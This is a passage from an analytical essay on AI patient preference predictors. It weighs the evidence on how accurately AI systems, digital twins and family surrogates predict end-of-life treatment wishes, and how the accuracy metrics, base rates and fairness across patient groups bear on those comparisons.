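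Such a finding is easy to oversimplify. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, mention research in which only 70 per cent of patients' end-of-life preferences are stable. In the 2014 review, however, 70 per cent was a threshold that most of the studies exceeded.

Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients changed their answers less than older people without serious illness. Preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, so surrogates may miss patients who want treatment partly because those patients are less consistent. People who had done some advance care planning, such as thinking about and discussing their future treatment, were also more stable. These people are more likely to have left instructions, so if that is right, proxies most often have to guess for the people whose answers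 are hardest to predict.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), disputes the view that preferences are generally stable. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers argue that earlier work found stability because it relied on studies in which patients were asked only twice, a short time apart. They also found no consistent sign that advance care planning makes preferences more stable.

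Much of the disagreement may come from how Murali and colleagues counted. They class a patient as unstable after any change at any point in a study, and patients were interviewed between two and seven times. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients change their answer between one interview and the next, independently each time. Test-retest agreement is then 85 per cent, but after seven interviews 62 per cent of the patients will have changed their answer at least once. Murali and colleagues also took the highest figure when a study reported several.

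In the review's analysis of the 15 better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their answers (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12), while the length of the follow-up made no visible difference. If people's views drifted steadily, longer studies should have found more change. Fifteen studies are too few to settle the question, but the result fits fluctuating answers better than lasting changes of mind. The influences listed in the review also fit this explanation, since they include depression, distress, a recent stay in hospital and misunderstanding one's prognosis.

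The wish to extend life, the preference that matters most for life support, may also be among the least stable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 participants, who rated how important six goals were to them. Only 61 per cent gave a stable rating throughout for extending life, compared with at least 80 per cent for each of the other five goals, such as being comfortable or staying independent.

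Test-retest agreement, or how well a person's earlier answer predicts a later one, is a useful comparison for a surrogate's accuracy, but it isn't a strict limit. A father with a firm preference might still give the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time, because he misreads the question or is having a bad day. Two of his answers would then match about 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), while a daughter who knew his real preference would match any one answer 89 per cent of the time. If he had instead truly changed his mind between two interviews, a perceptive daughter could have been right both times.

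The difference affects how much a predictor could improve on surrogates. If the inconsistency is all random error of this kind, at the same rate for everyone, a perfect predictor would score 89 per cent at the top of Kim's range, where reliability is 80 per cent, but only 72 per cent at the bottom, where it is 60 per cent. Surrogates, at 68 per cent, would be far from the best possible score in the first case and close to it in the second.

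### Putting both reference points into one score

Researchers often allow for people's inconsistency by reporting normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by test-retest agreement. If surrogates match 68 per cent of patients' answers, and patients give the same answer 80 per cent of the time when asked again, the surrogates' normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85 per cent.

A normalised score is always higher than the raw score it comes from, unless people are perfectly consistent, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. Earp and colleagues make this comparison in their 2026 paper. They describe a study in which language models imitated people who had given long interviews, and matched those people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own. They then suggest that about 85 per cent accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve.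 But the surrogates' 68 per cent is a raw score, and with test-retest agreement of 80 per cent it also normalises to 85 per cent. The models may still be better than surrogates, but comparing these two scores can't establish that.

Normalised accuracy also does not account for the base rate. Predicting "no" for everyone in the coma example requires no knowledge of the individual patients, yet it is right 75 per cent of the time. If patients agree with themselves 80 per cent of the time, that gives a normalised accuracy of 94 per cent, which could be mistaken for near-perfect knowledge of the patients.

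A better score measures how far a predictor gets from the base rate towards the person's own consistency:

share of the possible gain = (accuracy − base rate) / (test-retest agreement − base rate)

Here "base rate" means the accuracy of base-rate prediction on the same questions. The result is 0 for a predictor that does only as well as giving everyone the majority answer, and 1 for one that does as well as the person's own earlier answer. It can fall below 0, and a very good predictor could exceed 1 for the reason just given.

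The table compares the scores on invented cases. In every case, test-retest agreement is 80 per cent and the surrogates predict each answer as often as the patients give it.

| | Raw accuracy | Base rate | Normalised accuracy | Kappa | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, patients split 50–50 | 68% | 50% | 85% | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Surrogates, patients split 75–25 | 68% | 75% | 85% | 0.15 | −1.4 |
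| "No" for everyone, patients split 75–25 | 75% | 75% | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Better surrogates, patients split 75–25 | 78% | 75% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.6 |

The surrogates in the first two rows have identical raw and normalised scores. Only the last column shows that those in the first row have learned a good deal about their patients, while replacing those in the second row with a poll would produce fewer errors. Kappa is lower in the second row but still positive, because its baseline is random guessing rather than always giving the majority answer. The surrogates in the first and last rows are ten points apart in raw accuracy, yet both achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over the base rate.

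For the 2007 comparison, the numerator is 78.4 − 78.5, so the share of the possible gain is about zero as long as the patients' test-retest agreement was clearly above 78.5 per cent. If that agreement was 85 per cent, an AI system that scored 82 per cent on the same scenarios would have achieved about half of the possible gain. Its raw score would be only 3.5 points above the surrogates', which considerably understates the difference.

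This score has weaknesses too. When the base rate is close to test-retest agreement, the denominator is small, so a slight change in accuracy changes the score a lot. In the last row of the table, one more correct prediction in a hundred would raise it from 0.6 to 0.8. The score is meaningless if the base rate is higher than test-retest agreement, which can happen when nearly everyone gives the same answer and some people answer carelessly. It also treats all errors alike, so it doesn't show whether a predictor fails mainly on people with unusual wishes. Checking that still requires the four counts, as in the earlier table of 100 pairs. A study can use the score only if it measured all three quantities for the same people and the same questions.

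### Whether the patient's answer is the right target

All of these scores treat the patient's stated answer as the truth, but sometimes the question is too vague for that. Rid and Wendler criticise questionnaires that name an illness and a treatment but leave out what would happen afterwards. One might ask whether a person with Alzheimer's disease would want surgery for a life-threatening gallbladder infection, without describing their likely condition after the operation. A patient who imagines going home and a daughter who imagines months in hospital will give different answers even if she understands his values perfectly. Rid and Wendler want each question to state how burdensome the treatment is and how likely and long-lasting each possible outcome would be. Better questions might remove some of the errors now attributed to surrogates.

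The 68 per cent figure comes from hypothetical decisions, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in a hospital, where they must take in medical facts while frightened and grieving. An editorial on Bioethics Today points out that people are also poor at predicting how they themselves will feel and how far they will adapt. Someone may say for years that death would be better than a serious spinal cord injury, and then find after such an injury that life is worth living. A surrogate who predicted this change would be marked wrong for not matching the patient's earlier answer.

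As a partial remedy, Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data only, then compare them with what the patients say shortly before they lose capacity and again if they regain it. This would be much nearer to the real decision than a questionnaire that a healthy person fills in at home. But these patients would be ill and probably distressed, and Murali and colleagues link both to changes in what patients say they want.

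Some people have no settled preference to predict. A man who has never thought about ventilators will still tick "yes" or "no" if those are the only boxes, and his answer may depend on the wording or on who is in the room. In one trial that Murali and colleagues include, patients who started without a clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer. If the man's daughter predicts the other box, the test records an error, even though he had hardly any preference for her to get wrong. Rid and Wendler propose a survey that would ask people how strong each preference is, and researchers could use the answers to score firm preferences separately. A predictor that was right about nearly all firm preferences but failed on the rest would be far more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

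Even a clear and stable choice may be the wrong thing to predict. When Schwan asked what the personalised predictor should aim at, Earp and colleagues favoured a person's values over their actual choice, because that choice may come from an irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood, and they see no reason to reproduce these. The patient in their example has a morbid fear of needles, and they would give that patient intravenous drugs once the patient can no longer decide. They expect choice and values to agree in most cases.

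The needle case is persuasive partly because it is easy. An unconscious patient won't experience the fear, and hardly anyone regards a phobia as part of who they are. A dread of living on machines is much harder to classify. A patient might regard it as a panic she wishes she could overcome, or as her considered view of a decent death. A surrogate or programmer has to decide which it is before judging what fits the patient's values, and could easily decide in favour of the treatment they would want themselves.

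Aiming at values also makes a predictor harder to test. If a system predicts that a patient would accept a drug and the patient says he would refuse it, its developers can always reply that the refusal did not reflect his real values. To rule this out, researchers would need a record of his values that doesn't depend on the system. They could get one by asking him questions while he is calm, such as whether he would want doctors to ignore his fear of needles if he were unconscious. They could then compare predictions with his answer, which would again be a stated choice, but one about which of his reactions should count.

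The evidence so far doesn't suggest that patients' values are more stable than their choices about particular treatments. Murali and colleagues found that patients' broad goals, such as living longer or having less pain, changed just as often as their preferences about specific treatments and places of care.

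## Do AI systems predict a person's preferences better than people close to that person?

Two studies have compared AI systems with people close to a patient on the same predictions about the patient's medical preferences. The AI system was right more often in both. But the larger study covered only decisions about resuscitation, and its best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than assuming that everyone wants to be resuscitated. The smaller study had 12 patients. Outside medicine, researchers have built much more detailed models of individuals, but the best-known studies compare those models with the person's own repeated answers, not with the guesses of a spouse or friend.

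### Resuscitation in Switzerland

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) tested a patient preference predictor on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The system predicted whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

The researchers trained three models that differ in how much a hospital would have to know about the patient. The simplest uses only demographic data. The clinical model uses data that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain. The personalised model adds more detailed information about the individual. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast in which an AI researcher and an emergency doctor discuss the study, this included how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often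 they prayed and how lonely they were.

The researchers used fivefold cross-validation so that no model was tested on people it had already learned from. They split the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been tested. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

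One of the podcast's hosts, speaking from memory, says that the partners scored around 58 per cent and that about 800 of the participants had a partner in the study. If that score is roughly right, the gap of 12 or 13 points is too large to be sampling error.

It is unclear how much of that gap reflects knowledge of the patient. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from the same Swiss survey programme and found that 65.2 per cent of respondents would want to be resuscitated. Their sample differed from Starke's, so this is only a rough base rate. Someone who predicted "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, well ahead of the partners and about five points behind the best model. The podcast gives the demographic model's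 accuracy only as "above 60%", so that model may have been no better than assuming everybody wants CPR.

If people's test-retest agreement on this question is 80 per cent, the best model achieved about 36 per cent of the possible gain over the base rate, or (70.6 − 65.2) / (80 − 65.2). If agreement is 90 per cent, that share falls to about 22 per cent. The model's predictions therefore reflect some information about individuals, but not a great deal.

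On the same calculation, the partners score well below zero. But many of them answered "I don't know", according to Code & Cure, and their score of only 58 per cent suggests that the researchers counted those answers as misses. The Swiss survey of couples by Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues found that 27 per cent were wrong about their partner's wishes on CPR. If the same share were wrong here, the remaining 15 per cent did not know. If they had all guessed "yes", about two-thirds would have been right, which would have raised the partners' total to about 68 per cent and cut the model's lead from 12 or 13 points to two or three.

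This reconstruction uses rough figures, and the real numbers could be several points higher or lower. It still shows that the result depends heavily on how "don't know" answers are scored. A model that always answers yes or no gets credit when it guesses correctly, while a wife who admits that she isn't sure gets none. In a hospital her admission would be useful, because the doctors would know to look for other evidence. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a notice from Starke's own institute, is suitably careful and claims only that the AI did as well as relatives or better "in this test setup".

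Earp and colleagues describe the Swiss system as an early prototype resembling their own P4, although two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had criticised the P4. Starke and Jox had pointed out that language models sometimes give inconsistent answers, and thought it too optimistic to expect a P4 to overcome this soon. The resemblance is only partial, because even the personalised Swiss model learned from other people's choices. It uses facts about a person, such as how lonely he is and how often he prays, to predict what people like him tend to choose. The podcast's hosts report that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of people's values. The study therefore lends little support to the main hope for the P4, that a patient's own words would reveal where his wishes differ from those of similar people.

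The models also learned to reproduce wishes that rest partly on a misunderstanding. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents in the Meier and Vilpert analysis correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after CPR given outside hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. Suppose a daughter says that her father would refuse CPR if a doctor told him the real odds. She may well be right, but if he ticked "yes" in a survey without knowing the odds, the test would count her answer as wrong and a model's prediction of "yes" as right.

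### Twelve patients and their surrogates

Thiha and colleagues (2026) compared how well an AI system and surrogates predicted patients' answers in 12 patient-surrogate pairs. The AI system matched 81.7 per cent of the patients' answers, the surrogates alone matched 55.0 per cent and the surrogates with the system's help matched 61.7 per cent.

Those percentages exactly match 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, which fits five predictions for each of the 12 patients. The table shows how uncertain they are on that assumption. The wider ranges allow for correlation between the five answers from one family, since a surrogate who misunderstands the patient will tend to do so repeatedly. They assume a correlation of 0.3, which makes the 60 answers worth about 27 independent ones.

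| Who predicted | Correct out of 60 | Accuracy | 95% range, answers independent | 95% range, answers correlated within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 49 | 81.7% | 70–89% | 64–92% |
| Surrogates alone | 33 | 55.0% | 42–67% | 37–72% |
| Surrogates with AI help | 37 | 61.7% | 49–73% | 43–77% |

The AI system's 27-point lead over unaided surrogates is probably real for these questions, but its size is very uncertain. Allowing for correlated answers, the 95 per cent range for the lead is about 3 to 50 points. A single surrogate who got all five answers wrong would lower the group's score by eight points. These surrogates also did much worse than the usual 68 per cent. That may be chance, since 68 lies within the wider range for their score, or the scenarios may have been unusually difficult, in which case the AI system's score is more impressive than it looks.

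The help made little visible difference. With it, surrogates gave four more correct answers out of 60. Even if no other answers changed, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Even with the system's help, the surrogates remained far less accurate than the system itself. If both faced the same 60 questions, the system gave 12 more correct answers, so the surrogates must have got at least 12 questions wrong that the system got right. Perhaps they distrusted the system, or were confident that they knew better, like the couples who predicted each other's taste in films and food. Either way, a hospital can't assume that an accurate system will make the people it advises accurate.

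Detecting smaller differences requires much larger studies. In the invented hospital, the system scores 72 per cent and the relatives score 68. If exactly one of the two is right in 35 of every 100 cases, researchers would need about 1,700 independent predictions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A study of 12 families would have almost no chance of detecting it.

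### Digital twins and the figure of 85 per cent

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and answers as that person would. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to create them. An AI interviewer talked with more than 1,000 volunteers for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, according to Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that volunteer. They did not retrain the model, so whatever it knew about the volunteer came from the transcript.

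The volunteers and their twins both answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American public opinion, and the volunteers answered it again two weeks later. In the 2024 version of the paper, the twins matched about 69 per cent of the volunteers' answers, while the volunteers' second answers matched about 81 per cent of their first. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent, the study's best-known result.

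Earp and colleagues compared this score with surrogates' raw accuracy. Scientific American also treated it as a raw score, reporting that people's results and their twins' were "85 percent identical". People repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers, so a twin with a raw match of 85 per cent would have matched their answers more often than they did themselves.

The twins scored 69 per cent and surrogates 68, but these raw scores don't show that the two are equally good. The survey's questions often have more than two possible answers, so scoring 69 per cent on them could easily take more knowledge of the individual than scoring 68 per cent on questions about ventilators. Nobody can tell from these figures who predicts better, because none of the volunteers' relatives took the test.

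A later revision of the paper is more informative because it separates the twins' results by the kind of evidence they learned from. Scores are normalised so that 100 per cent is people's own consistency over two weeks. The last column, added here, shows how much of the gap between the demographic twin's score and 100 per cent each kind of evidence closes.

| Information given to the model | Normalised accuracy | Share of the remaining distance covered |
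|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% | 0 |
| Survey answers | 82% | 0.31 |
| Interview | 83% | 0.35 |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 0.46 |

A model given only a few demographic facts about someone already scores 74. Adding two hours of conversation raises the score by a useful nine points, but most of the headline score is achievable without it. The demographic twin reflects a language model's impression of what such people think, so it isn't quite a base rate. A simple count of their actual answers might predict better.

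The interview and the survey answers also overlap a good deal. Each alone covers about a third of the distance, and together they cover less than half. More data of the same sort will probably bring smaller and smaller gains.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different method. For *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset, they put more than 500 questions to more than 2,000 people, then had a language model predict some of each person's answers from the rest. The model's predictions were right 71.72 per cent of the time, ten points below the 81.72 per cent of the time that people gave the same answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent, slightly above Park's 85.

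### Human scores that nobody measured

Some claims that AI predicts preferences better than families do rely on a human accuracy figure that was not measured in the same study. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. It compared the model with a "typical" caregiver accuracy of 50 per cent. Random guessing between two options would average 50 per cent, and the reviews of surrogates report a much higher average, so a model could beat this benchmark and still be less accurate than most families.

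The 50 patients in that study were also synthetic. The researchers generated 48 answers for each of them from the choices of real patients. Generated answers follow the pattern that produced them, and that pattern may be easier for a model to infer than the reasons behind a real cancer patient's choices.

The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, from structured scenarios and then suggests treatment choices in new ones. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. That would be an excellent score if it held up, but the project page doesn't give the number of participants. The true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 98 per cent if the figure stands for 13 matches out of 15, or from about 80 to 91 per cent if it stands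 for 130 out of 150.

It would also help to know whether participants chose before or after they saw the system's suggestion. The Singapore team wants the P4 to help people think through their own decisions, and showing the suggestion first makes sense for that purpose. But people often go along with a reasonable suggestion, so their agreement after seeing it would overstate how well the system could predict the choice of someone who can no longer speak. The page reports no score for relatives on the same scenarios.

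### Knowing the person or knowing people

A digital twin, an AI model of a particular person, can match most of that person's answers just by giving common answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested more directly whether twins capture how people differ, comparing people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation between people.

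This result is compatible with the 72 per cent accuracy of the twins in *Twin-2K-500*, because predictions can be accurate simply by capturing what people have in common, whereas correlation measures only how well they track the differences between people. In the earlier coma example, the 100 invented surrogates matched 68 per cent of the patients' answers, but their predictions had a correlation of just 0.15 with those answers.

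Detailed personal data did help the twins in the 19 studies predict who would score higher or lower than others, but it did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, as one would expect from a model that leans towards the typical response. The twins predicted better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so people with less common views were again the most likely to get a wrong prediction.

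Some of the earlier figures for spouses were higher than 0.2, including 0.51 for attitudes, interests and purchases and 0.27 for new product ideas. The comparison is loose because the twins faced different questions, many of them from psychology experiments in which a spouse might do no better. Still, it is a reason for caution before concluding from a high accuracy score that a twin knows a person better than their spouse does.

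Part of the difficulty seems to be in how language models use personal evidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney after seeing 20 of that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. Yet they did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions correctly predicted 82.4 per cent of the person's other choices, or 76.1 per cent when respondents could also decline to choose.

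An ordinary statistical model may therefore be the better tool when someone has already made many choices of the same kind. This is more likely in shopping than in medical care, since hardly anyone has answered 20 questions about ventilators. The result also depends on the task. Choices about who should get a kidney probably follow a few fairly simple rules, such as favouring the younger patient, but the wish to refuse a feeding tube may not.

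Newer language models outperform the ones in these studies and may be better at learning from a person's past decisions. But no model can recover a wish that isn't reflected in its data. A daughter sometimes knows something the data don't include, such as a remark her father made at his brother's funeral, and the system could use it only if she passed it on.

### Testing on real patients

All of these tests use survey answers, experiments or imagined situations. A project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is meant to use the records of actual patients. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025), its developer, Ahmad, gives a machine learning model data on injury severity, medical history, earlier medical choices and demographics. He hopes eventually to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, close to the surrogates' average.

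Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives to confirm it, which he regards as the main limitation of his test. This will probably also bias the score. Patients who refused life support, or whose families refused it for them, are much less likely to survive, so most survivors will be people who were treated and recovered. Many of them will be glad they were treated, including some who would have refused beforehand. A model that predicted "yes" for everyone could score well above two-thirds among these survivors, and the test would never count its errors about the patients who died.

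## Is it enough for an AI system to match a human proxy's accuracy?

Matching a relative's accuracy is enough for some uses of an AI system but not for others. A system that is only as accurate as relatives may help a patient who has none, and when it agrees with a patient's daughter, it can make the medical team more confident in her answer. But when the two disagree, its accuracy gives the team no reason to choose its answer over hers. It may also serve patients with unusual wishes much worse than their relatives would.

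The argument for the parity standard, which accepts an AI system once it is as accurate as the human proxy, is short:

1. The patient cannot decide, so someone or something has to decide for him.
2. Hospitals accept the decisions of human proxies at their present accuracy.
3. A system with the same accuracy would do no worse.
4. Hospitals should therefore accept the system too.

Prince and colleagues similarly argue that AI may predict preferences more reliably than surrogates do, even if imperfectly, though they would make the prediction only one component of the decision. The argument is attractive because anyone who rejects a system for being wrong three times in ten has to explain why they trust a daughter who is wrong just as often. Hospitals may accept relatives for reasons other than accuracy, but even if accuracy is the only reason, the argument has other weaknesses.

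### Whether anyone has to rely on a prediction

Someone does have to decide whether the father in a coma should be resuscitated. If nobody does, the team will normally try to restart his heart when it stops, so not deciding usually has the same effect as choosing resuscitation.

However, he could have answered it himself years earlier. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, thinks it would be easy to give people very strong incentives to write advance directives. Mertes, another critic of the personalised predictor (P4), compares the advance directive to a simple hammer that would have done the job more efficiently. In 2026, Earp and colleagues replied that decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success. They also cite Morrison and colleagues' summary of the research, which found no evidence that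 planning ahead influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

Very strong incentives might well get people to write directives when encouragement alone has not, but that would achieve little if existing directives make as little difference as Morrison's summary suggests.

Ballantyne and Style, who are otherwise critical of the P4 proposal, suggest that a P4 could also help people write directives by filling in a draft for them to correct while they still can. A draft with about 70 per cent of its answers right would save some work, and the person could fix the rest, provided they read it before signing. This may be the best use for a system that is no more accurate than a relative.

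### Equal scores, different patients

An AI system that is as accurate as human proxies does no worse than they do on average, but it can do worse for a particular group of patients.

Suppose that 1,000 patients face the same decision about a ventilator. In a majority group of 800, 80 per cent would refuse it, compared with 30 per cent in a minority group of 200. Relatives predict correctly 70 per cent of the time in both groups, whatever the patient's answer. The AI system predicts that everyone would refuse.

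| | Relatives | System |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the majority group | 560 of 800 (70%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Correct in the minority group | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Correct overall | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Patients who want the ventilator but get a prediction of refusal | 90 | 300 |
| Patients who would refuse but get a prediction that they want it | 210 | 0 |

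If the hospital replaced the relatives with the system, 80 more patients in the majority group would get what they want, but 80 fewer would in the minority group, for whom the system would be less accurate than a coin toss. The kind of error would also change, with more than three times as many people losing a ventilator they wanted.

Real systems are less crude, but their supporters acknowledge some of this risk. In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that a population-based patient preference predictor (PPP) would help patients whose preferences are not too unusual for people of their background. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler's claim about the accuracy of a PPP concerns an "average person". The review by Refolo and colleagues found that critics repeatedly warn that systems could reinforce biases already in health data. Some of the experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate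 Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* also worried about bias against minority groups.

Relatives' errors also differ between groups. In Schmid's study, Black and White surrogates tended to err in opposite directions. A fair test would therefore compare the system with relatives separately in each group, which takes a lot of participants. In a study the size of the Swiss one, with 1,811 people, a group making up 5 per cent of the sample has about 90 members. If the system were ten points less accurate for that group, researchers would miss the difference about half the time. They would also miss people whose wishes are unusual for purely personal reasons, because those people don't belong to any group that researchers would think to check.

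An AI system has an advantage over family proxies because its developers can look for a pattern in its errors and correct it with better data, which can't be done with a thousand separate families. Until the developers correct the pattern, every hospital that uses the system will make the same mistake about the same kinds of patient.

### How accurate a P4 would have to be

Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a P4 would only have to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they put at around chance. This makes the proposed minimum hard to interpret, because surrogates are actually right 68 per cent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, somewhat better than chance might mean 55 per cent, whereas somewhat better than real surrogates would mean a little over 70.

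Rzepiński and colleagues asked for far more than a human proxy's accuracy. They want certainty that a decision based on a P4 will match the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answered in 2026 that no surrogate could meet that standard, and perhaps not even the patient could. That seems right, given how often people change their answers.

Biller-Andorno and colleagues hold that a P4 must clearly outperform surrogates if it is used to challenge them, and a simple calculation supports this view. Suppose that surrogates are right 68 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that the system's errors are independent of theirs. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the table shows how often it is the system.

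| Accuracy of the system | Share of disagreements in which the system is right |
|---|---|
| 68% | 50% |
| 72% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 85% | 73% |
| 90% | 81% |

If the system is only as accurate as the daughter, a doctor who always sides with it when the two disagree will do no better than by tossing a coin. A lead of four percentage points barely improves those odds. To be right in three out of four disagreements, the system would need to be about 86 per cent accurate, which may be close to the limit set by patients' own inconsistency.

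In practice, the system and the surrogate would probably tend to make errors on the same patients, because some patients are hard for anyone to predict. They would then disagree less often, and the more accurate one would be right in a larger share of their disagreements. But if they were equally accurate, each would still be right in half of them.

An AI system that only matches a human proxy's accuracy is more useful when the two agree. If each is right 68 per cent of the time when choosing between two options, and their errors are independent, they would give the same answer for about 56 patients in 100, and that answer would be right 82 per cent of the time. The benefit would be smaller if they tended to make the same errors. Still, the team can be more confident in the proxy's answer when the system agrees with it.

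Rahimzadeh worries that surrogates may feel they have more to prove once a P4 has contradicted them. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with clinicians, and that they could choose not to look at the prediction. They add that a disagreement might reveal whether a surrogate is acting on their own needs or values instead of the patient's. It might, and it is sensible to ask the daughter for her reasons. But if the system is right in only half of such disagreements, nobody has grounds to demand stronger reasons from her than before.

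### Costs and other benefits

Ballantyne and Style object that arguing from a small gain in accuracy overlooks what a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would require. They list data security and governance, regulation, the time people would spend creating their digital twins, training for clinicians and the work of fitting the system into hospital care. If the system is only as accurate as relatives, some other benefit has to justify the effort and expense.

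Rahimzadeh asks where to set the evidence thresholds for AI systems and which measures to use when comparing them with people. The choice of measure can decide the result. In the example of the 1,000 patients, AI and relatives are equally accurate, but far fewer people would lose a ventilator they want if relatives decided.

In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can assume a P4 will be accurate enough, and that the strongest case for one would be a significant improvement in accuracy. But they argue that a P4 that was only as accurate as surrogates could still have other advantages. It could answer faster, take some of the burden off relatives and use data from recent weeks, when the patient may have been out of touch with the family. Each additional use could also be fairly cheap once the system exists, and companies will develop much of the underlying technology anyway.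 Earp and colleagues would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis.

Speed matters if a patient's heart may stop tonight and nobody can reach the family, but much less if the patient has been in a coma for weeks. And a P4 is fast only if someone has already obtained permission, collected the patient's data and built the model.

How much a prediction relieves relatives depends on how doctors present it. Kusterbeck, a journalist who covers medicine, reports that Wendler would present it as a default, which the team would follow unless the surrogate had reason to think the patient would want something else. A surrogate who didn't know the patient's wishes would then not feel completely responsible. But the relief comes largely from letting the system's answer stand, so the surrogates who benefit most are also the least likely to catch its errors. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction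 that contradicts the surrogate's view could cause stress, and want researchers to test this.

Even if companies build the language model anyway, hospitals would still have to protect the data and train their staff.

### Patients who have no surrogate

Some patients have no relatives or friends to speak for them. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 as accurate as a surrogate would give these patients some personal input into decisions that would otherwise have none. This is their best argument for parity, and it may even justify accepting lower accuracy. For these patients, a P4 should be compared with a doctor's guess, which is 63 per cent accurate according to one summary, and with the most common answer among similar patients, rather than with a surrogate. If it is more accurate than both, it could help them without reaching surrogates' 68 per cent.

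These patients' preferences are also the hardest to predict. Earp and colleagues would ideally get a patient's permission to use personal data before the patient loses capacity. Failing that, they suggest asking a surrogate for consent or using only public information, such as blog posts and social media, though they expect predictions based only on public information to be less accurate. If a patient has no surrogate and never gave permission, the system could use only public information, if any exists.

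The existing comparisons with surrogates do not show how well a system would work for a patient who has no family or close friends. Every patient in those studies had a surrogate, and people with nobody close to them may want different things. If a hospital treats the prediction as a default, it will always be followed for such a patient because no family member can object, so a doctor or an independent advocate would have to check it.

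### Reading the evidence instead of predicting from it

A hospital could ask patients who live alone for permission and a short interview before they fall seriously ill. But if it can interview a patient to predict what he wants, it can also just ask him. Marchegiani makes this point in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, as part of a dilemma for P4s in general.

According to Marchegiani, a P4 has two aims: to predict the patient's choice correctly, and to base the prediction on the patient's own expressed beliefs and values. If the patient's emails, messages and other records contain relevant evidence of these, the family could read it directly, along with its date and context, so the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer, but will draw it from patterns in what other people have written. Even a correct answer would then be no more personal than a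 PPP's, and the family could easily mistake it for the patient's own view.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if life support saved her. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 could only repeat this, without mentioning that she said it recently and in a serious conversation. In another version, her records contain nothing relevant to the question, yet the P4 reports that she wants to stay on life support.

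The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and her messages often repeat that view. Recently she has told a friend she has doubts, while telling her family what they expect to hear. A model trained on all her messages will tend to reproduce the view that appears most often, even if she no longer holds it.

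Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a "patient preference retriever". It would search the patient's records for passages related in meaning to the decision and show them word for word, with dates and links to the originals. It would also sort them into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would judge what the passages mean.

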